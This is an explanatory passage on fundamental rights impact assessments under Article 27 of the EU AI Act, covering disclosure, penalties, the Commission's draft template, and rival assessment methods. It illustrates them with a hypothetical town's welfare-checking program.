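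To make deployers face the question earlier, ENNHRI recommends that the template include the "zero questions" from HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method for assessing AI risks: whether AI is the most appropriate solution, whether the deployer has considered alternatives without automation, and what would happen if it did not use the system. None of the six elements requires deployers to answer these questions. ENNHRI gives the example of Rotterdam, where an assessment under the Dutch IAMA model concluded that the city should not use a fraud detection system because of doubts about its transparency and legality. The case shows that an assessment can end a project, but it is weak evidence for ENNHRI's claim that member states already apply the principle.

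### Who sees the results

Every deployer must send the completed template to the market surveillance authority, with one exception. In urgent cases, for instance to protect public security or people's lives, an authority can allow the use of a system that has not yet gone through its conformity assessment. The deployer may then be exempt from notifying the market surveillance authority, but it must still do the fundamental rights impact assessment.

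The public sees less, because only public authorities and those acting on their behalf have to register their use of a system in the EU database, as the European Commission's *Article 49* page sets out. They must enter summaries of the FRIA and any data protection impact assessment (DPIA), according to the Commission's *Annex VIII* page. Banks, insurers and private hospitals that do not act for a public authority do not have to register, so some organisations must carry out an FRIA because they provide a public service but do not have to tell the public anything about it.

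Police, migration, asylum and border authorities register in a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. They enter only the deployer's contact details, the name of the person submitting them, and a link to the provider's entry, not the FRIA summary. The good reasons for hiding some operational details from suspects hardly explain why the national authorities with access to the section should not see a summary.

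Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain more. As of its 2025 statement, ENNHRI counted human rights institutions with this power under Article 77 in at least 15 member states. The original article let them request documents directly from the deployer. Since the Digital Omnibus on AI, they go through the market surveillance authority, which must give them access without undue delay and obtain the documents from the deployer if necessary. They can still ask the deployer directly where other laws give them that power. Going through the authority could help a small institution that a deployer might otherwise ignore, but it also makes the institution depend on how quickly the authority works.

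A family whose benefit has stopped may be able to see only the summary of the FRIA in a database. ENNHRI connects this to the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the Charter. European courts have held that people need the relevant information to challenge a decision, and ENNHRI concludes that deployers should publish their findings in open registers, with narrow exceptions for trade secrets and national security. The argument is strong where the FRIA explains why a system treats some people worse than others, but weaker as a case for publishing everything, because a person usually contests an individual decision and the assessment describes the system's use in general.

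### What happens to a deployer that ignores the duty

Article 99 of the Act provides for fines of up to €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher, for breaches of listed duties, but Article 27 is not on the list. The Digital Omnibus on AI added certain duties of cooperation between companies to the list in 2026 and again left Article 27 out. Member states must still set "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for every infringement of the Act, but they can choose warnings or other non-monetary measures and decide how far authorities can fine public bodies. A bank that skips its FRIA could therefore face a substantial fine in one country and a warning in another.

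As a small exception, the AI Office itself supervises some systems, mainly those built on a general-purpose AI model by the model's own developer and those that are part of very large online platforms. In these cases it can impose the €15 million or 3% fine for breaching any applicable provision of the Act, including Article 27. However, its power covers a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same group of companies, so it does not cover an ordinary municipality or insurer that buys its software.

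A public authority that skips the FRIA might be fined indirectly. Article 26, which is on the list of duties that carry fines, obliges public authorities to comply with the registration rules. An authority that has done no FRIA has no findings to summarise, so it cannot complete its registration. A regulator could treat this as a breach of Article 26, if its country allows fines against public bodies. The argument would not work against police and migration authorities, because they do not submit the summary.

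The GDPR fills part of the gap. An organisation that fails to do a required DPIA risks a fine of up to €10 million, or 2% of its worldwide turnover. This protects people only as far as the DPIA does, and a deployer that does a careful DPIA but no FRIA does not risk this fine. The GDPR also lets member states exempt public bodies from fines, and Belgium has done so. Rijo (2026), in *Zuid-Kempen school group faces 1,000 euro GDPR fine after EU adviser's view*, reports that an Advocate General, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, has given the opinion that privately run schools with state subsidies fall outside the Belgian exemption. If the court agrees, such a school could be fined for a missing DPIA while a Belgian municipality could not, even though Article 27 demands the most from public bodies.

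### The draft questionnaire

On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the template that deployers will have to submit. *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* describes it as a set of questions that follow the order of Article 27(1). The AI Office prepared the template with input from FRA. A draft explanatory notice gives guidance on which deployers must do an FRIA, when, and how it relates to the provider's duties. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to apply by 4 December 2026 to try the draft on one of their own systems. Once the template is final, deployers must use it, and an online version will make it easier to fill in.

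The Commission defends the format as simple. A small town may have nobody who knows the case law on non-discrimination or social assistance, and fixed questions at least give its staff a place to start. The questions also help an authority compare hundreds of notifications. The AI Office had little freedom over the format, because Article 27(5) requires a questionnaire that helps deployers comply "in a simplified manner".

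The objection is that a questionnaire cannot capture the context in which a deployer uses a system. Both towns in the earlier example could truthfully answer that a staff member can overrule the score. But in the first town that person reads the file before anything happens, while in the second the family has already lost its payment. More precise questions would expose this difference, but nobody can write them for every benefit office, hospital and border post, so someone who knows the place has to recognise what matters there.

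In its statement, ENNHRI accepts the template but recommends fuller guidelines, with a method and examples from different sectors, and people with fundamental rights expertise on every assessment. It fears that organisations will hand the task to their data protection officers to save time. It also wants deployers to involve the people affected and to consider harm to society as a whole, including to democracy and the environment. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, criticises the article itself for having too narrow a scope and too few procedural safeguards.

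The Commission has met some of these requests. It is holding the public consultation that ENNHRI wanted, and the explanatory notice addresses which deployers the duty applies to. A template cannot restore the duty to consult affected people, which the final negotiations removed, but it could include questions about whether deployers consulted anyone and what they changed as a result. Authorities could then at least see which deployers had consulted nobody. Deployers can also still carry out a fuller assessment first and enter its conclusions in the form.

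## Two methods for carrying out the assessment

Article 27 lists what a deployer must write down but gives no method for judging how serious a risk is. A deployer that wants to do more than fill in the Commission's form can use either of two published methods. Alessandro Mantelero's 2024 method is mainly for rating risks. The other, which ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published in December 2025, is mainly for organising the work and reaching a decision.

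### Rating each right separately

Mantelero presents his method as the building blocks of a template for Article 27, though he thinks it also suits AI systems outside the article's scope. In the first stage, planning and scoping, the deployer describes the system, its purpose and where it will run, and identifies the people and rights it may affect. The deployer also asks whether the task needs AI.

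Risk analysis comes next. For each right, the deployer rates four factors as low, medium, high or very high.

| Factor | What the deployer asks | Low | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | How likely is the harm? | Improbable | Highly likely |
| Exposure | How much of the group at risk could it reach? | Few people | Almost everyone |
| Gravity | How badly would it impair the right? | Minor harm | Serious or irreversible harm |
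| Effort | How hard would it be to overcome the harm? | Some time or annoyance | Impossible to overcome |

The deployer combines probability and exposure to get the likelihood of the harm, and gravity and effort to get its severity, reading each result from a four-by-four matrix. The deployer then combines likelihood and severity in the same way to get the level of risk for that right. A system that will almost certainly harm a few people may get the same likelihood as one with a small chance of harming everyone, but the separate ratings for probability and exposure stay on record, and the two cases call for different remedies.

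The deployer never averages the results across rights. If a hospital's triage system gets most patients treated faster but puts those who speak the local language poorly at a disadvantage, the gain in access to healthcare does not reduce the rating for discrimination. The deployer may still have a lawful reason for limiting a right, but it has to make that argument openly, after rating the harm.

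In the last stage, risk management, the deployer chooses measures against each risk and rates the right again to see how much risk remains. It repeats the exercise when the system or its surroundings change.

### Points and headcounts

Mantelero developed this method partly in response to models that turn harm to rights into a score. Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire for automated decisions in which each answer earns points, and the total determines which safeguards an agency must adopt. Mantelero objects that rights account for at most 20 of its 126 points. That is about 16%, and the lowest of the tool's four impact levels extends to 25%, so even the worst possible answers on rights would not be enough on their own to move a system out of the lowest level. In practice, a system that harmful would usually also earn points elsewhere, for its data or its complexity.

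Mantelero also criticizes a proposal that the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national institute for data science and AI, wrote for the Council of Europe. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021) measures the reach of a harm partly by fixed bands for the number of people affected. In Mantelero's example, a system that harmed all 5,000 patients with a rare disease would fall into the lowest band. On his own scale, exposure would be very high because the harm reaches the whole group.

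The Council of Europe did not keep the bands in HUDERIA, the method it adopted in November 2024. Users consider the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of harm, and judge scope in context. This removes the rare-disease problem but makes results less uniform.

Mantelero's relative measure has its own weakness, because the result depends on how the deployer defines the group. The 5,000 patients are everyone with the disease, but only 0.05% of ten million insured people. A harm to 2% of a system's 20 million users would also count as low exposure, although it affects 400,000 people. A careful deployer would record the absolute number as well.

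*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a note for applicants to the EU's research programmes, combines the method with the ethics review that their projects already undergo. The Commission's research department published the note in May 2026, but it is expert advice, not official EU guidance. It contains one questionnaire for researchers and another for reviewers, along with a long annex of examples and a case study. One example is a robot companion for schoolchildren, which may affect freedom of thought as well as education because it can pass on values to children who talk to it.

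The research version's most interesting addition is the questionnaire for reviewers, who have no stake in the project and examine its ratings before the work goes ahead. Under Article 27, by contrast, a deployer rates its own plans and sends the result to an authority that does not have to approve it.

### An assessment that ends in a decision

ECNL and the Danish Institute, Denmark's national human rights institution, wrote mainly for public authorities. ECNL's *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), which presents the work, warns against reducing the duty to a checklist and says an assessment must inform the decision to deploy, "not merely justify" it. The guide includes a questionnaire, to which AlgorithmWatch and the researcher Michele Loi contributed extensively. It must therefore differ from a checklist in who answers the questions and what happens to the answers.

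*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, a learning module from ECNL, divides the process into five phases. The fifth, consultation, runs alongside the other four.

| Phase | What the deployer does | What Article 27 requires |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and scoping | Defines the system and its use, and decides who will do the work, when, with what resources and with whose advice | A description of the use, but no plan for the assessment |
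| Assessing and mitigating | Uses scenarios to identify risks, rates their severity and likelihood, and chooses measures | Specific risks, human oversight, and measures if the risks materialise, but no scenarios or ratings |
| Decision and public reporting | Decides whether to deploy in view of the remaining risks, and publishes a summary | No explicit decision and no publication; a separate rule makes most public authorities register a summary |
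| Monitoring and review | Checks whether the measures work, and updates the assessment | An update when the deployer considers that an element has changed |
| Consultation throughout | Involves affected people or their representatives, experts and civil society | Nothing; Recital 96 only encourages it |

A scenario is a short account of how the system could harm a particular kind of person. To write one, the assessor has to think through what happens after a wrong result, including who receives the letter, whether they understand it and how long they wait. An assessor who writes only a general heading such as "risk of discrimination" can skip these questions.

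ECNL also lists signs of a weak assessment, such as a conclusion of "minimal risk" without evidence, or staff training as the main safeguard. If the assessment considers no alternative, including doing without AI, the deployer had probably decided to use the system before starting. Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute looks for a senior person who is accountable for the assessment, and for a team with human rights expertise that is allowed to advise against the system.

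Much of what the guide adds was in the Parliament's text until the trilogues removed it: consultation, wider publication and a point at which the deployer may have to stop. ECNL, which had campaigned for these rules, now recommends them as good practice. It argues that a deployer cannot accurately assess every impact without input from the people affected, their representatives and civil society. This is often true in practice, and an authority could reasonably ask a deployer what its claims are based on. But the guide is voluntary, and deployers who don't want to consult are the least likely to follow it.

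### One town, two assessments

A hypothetical town pays housing benefit to 4,000 people. Each year its staff visit 800 of them, chosen at random, to check their claims, and payments continue during the check. The town now wants to buy a program that picks the 200 claims most likely to contain errors. Staff would visit only those 200 people, but the town would pause their payments during the check, which takes about six weeks. In a trial on last year's files, 150 of the 200 selected claims contained no errors.

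The example is invented, but governments have used similar systems. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud, because the law authorizing it violated the right to private life.

Following Mantelero, the town would first ask whether it needs the program. If most errors come from a confusing application form, a better form might prevent more of them. If the town still wants the program, its ratings might look like this:

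| Right | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social assistance | Very high | Low or high | High | High |
| Data protection | Medium | Very high | Medium | Low |
| Respect for the home | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Non-discrimination | Low | Low | High | High |

The main problem, shown in the first row, is that people with correct claims will almost certainly go without their money, and back payment will not return a flat to someone evicted for rent arrears. The level of exposure depends on the comparison group. The 150 people are fewer than 4% of everyone who receives the benefit, but 75% of those whose payments the town pauses. A town that wanted a mild result would compare them with all recipients, and the four-step scale has no rule against this.

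The third row shows an improvement, since 600 fewer people a year would have an official in their home. Under a points system, the town could count this as offsetting the paused payments. Mantelero's method rules that out, so the town has to address the paused payments themselves. The obvious fix is to keep paying during the check, as the town does now. The town would then rate the right again and find the probability much lower.

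Under the guide from ECNL and the Danish Institute, the town starts by putting a senior official in charge, reserving time and money, and contacting a tenants' association and an organisation of migrants. The town and these groups then write scenarios together. One might concern a woman who rents a room informally and has no lease in her name. She misunderstands a letter written in official language and sends the wrong document, which extends the six weeks to three months.

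The trial on old files would not have revealed this, because it measured only whether claims were correct. ECNL mentions the same kinds of problem in its discussion of welfare systems: language barriers, mismatched documents, informal housing, and data that stand in for origin and lead to false suspicions. The scenario raises the assessed severity of the harm and suggests new measures, such as a telephone call before any deadline expires.

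The town then decides whether to go ahead, narrow the use, wait or give up, and publishes its reasons. After six months it compares what happened with what it expected. This process takes longer than filling in four columns, and a small tenants' association may not have the staff to help every office that asks. If the town ignores what it hears, the consultation may make a bad plan look better than it is.

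Either method could lead the town to keep paying during checks, but the records would differ. Mantelero's ratings let an authority see at a glance which right is most at risk and whether a measure has changed anything. The guide produces a record of who objected, who decided and why, which is more useful to a claimant's lawyer. A town could sensibly use Mantelero's scales in the guide's second phase, where ECNL also asks for ratings of severity and likelihood.

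### What makes a harm serious

Both methods depend on the assessor having good reasons to rate a harm "high" or "medium". In *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, Malgieri and Santos (2025) doubt that existing models give assessors enough help with this. In their view, words such as "gravity", "intensity" and "magnitude" are synonyms for severity, so they do not explain it. Mantelero breaks gravity down into intensity, consequences and duration. Malgieri and Santos consider these elements important but say that he does not turn them into criteria that an assessor can apply.

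Malgieri and Santos's proposal tries to reconcile two ways of thinking about rights. Lawyers usually ask whether someone has violated a right, while risk managers ask how likely and how severe a harm would be. They measure "interference" with a right, which comes in degrees. For example, staring at a stranger in a crowd interferes slightly with that person's private life, while filming them through their living-room window interferes a great deal. A court may call an interference a violation once it is serious enough.

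Assessors consider three aspects of severity. The legal aspect covers how seriously the law treats a breach of the relevant rules, how long the breach lasts, how far it reaches, whether it can be reversed, and whether it breaks several laws at once. The social aspect covers how the individual, the group and society see the interference. The third aspect is the effect on people's lives, including their money and well-being. Assessors rate each parameter as low, medium or high and then judge the case as a whole.

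In the town, the second test would identify a harm that a lawyer working alone might miss. An inspector's visit is short and appears to do no lasting damage, but a claimant may experience it as an accusation. Only claimants can tell the town that, so the test supports the guide's insistence on consultation. Mantelero's category of gravity can include the same information, but a deployer can fill it in without asking anyone.

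The first test works best where detailed rules exist, as in data protection. It helps less with social assistance, where most rules are national and vary. Malgieri and Santos's method also ends with human judgement, so two assessors could still disagree, but they would have to disagree about something specific, such as how much six weeks matters to a family without savings. Malgieri has ties to both methods. He launched the 2023 appeal for a stronger FRIA with Mantelero, and ECNL thanks him for his advice on the guide.

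A deeper objection to any rating of this kind is that a right can be violated with little measurable harm. Suppose the program selects someone because of their nationality, but the check finds nothing wrong and the payments never stop. The town may still have violated the person's right to equal treatment. Malgieri and Santos cite scholars who point out that EU judges need no proof of harm to find a violation. The town should therefore ask whether each part of its plan is lawful before it rates anything. The Parliament wanted a similar step, but the final article does not include it.

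### People who fall between the categories

The town rated the probability of discrimination as low because the trial seemed reassuring. The program selected 5% of women and 5% of men, and 5% of migrants and 5% of everyone else. Suppose that each combination of these categories contains 1,000 people, and that the 200 selected claims break down as follows:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
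| Migrants | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Others | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Migrant women and non-migrant men are nine times as likely to face a check as migrant men and non-migrant women, yet the totals for women, men, migrants and non-migrants are all equal. Real figures would rarely be this neat, but an assessor who examines one category at a time can easily miss a milder version of the pattern.

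Lasek-Markey and Hogan make this kind of overlap central to their analysis of the FRIA. They use the term intersectionality for disadvantages that arise from a combination of characteristics, such as sex and origin, and that neither characteristic would produce alone. Article 27 requires the deployer to name the categories of people likely to be affected, but not to combine them.

Neither method solves this automatically. Mantelero's method would reveal the problem if the town treated migrant women as a separate group. With the guide, someone at a meeting might raise it, provided the town had invited migrant women and not only the chair of a migrants' association. The town should also calculate the rates for combined groups, though in small groups a few cases can change a percentage a lot.

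Rating each right separately can also hide how harms add up for one person. Because of the same score, she may lose her payments, have her data examined without good reason and face discrimination. The assessment would still show three medium ratings, however serious the combined effect on her life. Malgieri and Santos's parameter for several breaches at once addresses part of this problem. The town could adopt it and keep Mantelero's ban on offsetting, because counting harms together does not require subtracting benefits from them.

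### Can deployers do any of this?

For *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence* (2025), FRA interviewed people who develop, sell and use AI. Riehle (2026) notes in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems* that the study covered education, employment, migration, law enforcement and public benefits. FRA found that many people working with high-risk systems do not know how to systematically assess or reduce risks to fundamental rights.

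In slides on the study, FRA (2025) reported that the assessments it came across did not systematically consider these risks and that measures against them were fragmented. Awareness had grown somewhat since its 2020 research but remained limited. The study shows what deployers were starting from, but its interviews cannot establish how common the problem is across Europe. It also could not test how well any FRIA method works, because the duty had not yet begun.

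The official assigned the assessment may be a data protection officer with a few days to spare, which is a problem for both methods. Mantelero's method relies on experts who know the case law, and Malgieri and Santos point out that even experts have little solid guidance on how to rate a risk to a right. The method from ECNL and the Danish Institute needs a team with human rights skills and enough authority to tell the mayor to drop a project.

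FRA recommends questionnaires, training, help with detecting bias, and guidance with examples for particular fields. It also wants more evidence on which methods of assessing and reducing risks work. An official with only a few days for the assessment would probably find a worked case from another town's benefit office more useful than a better matrix.
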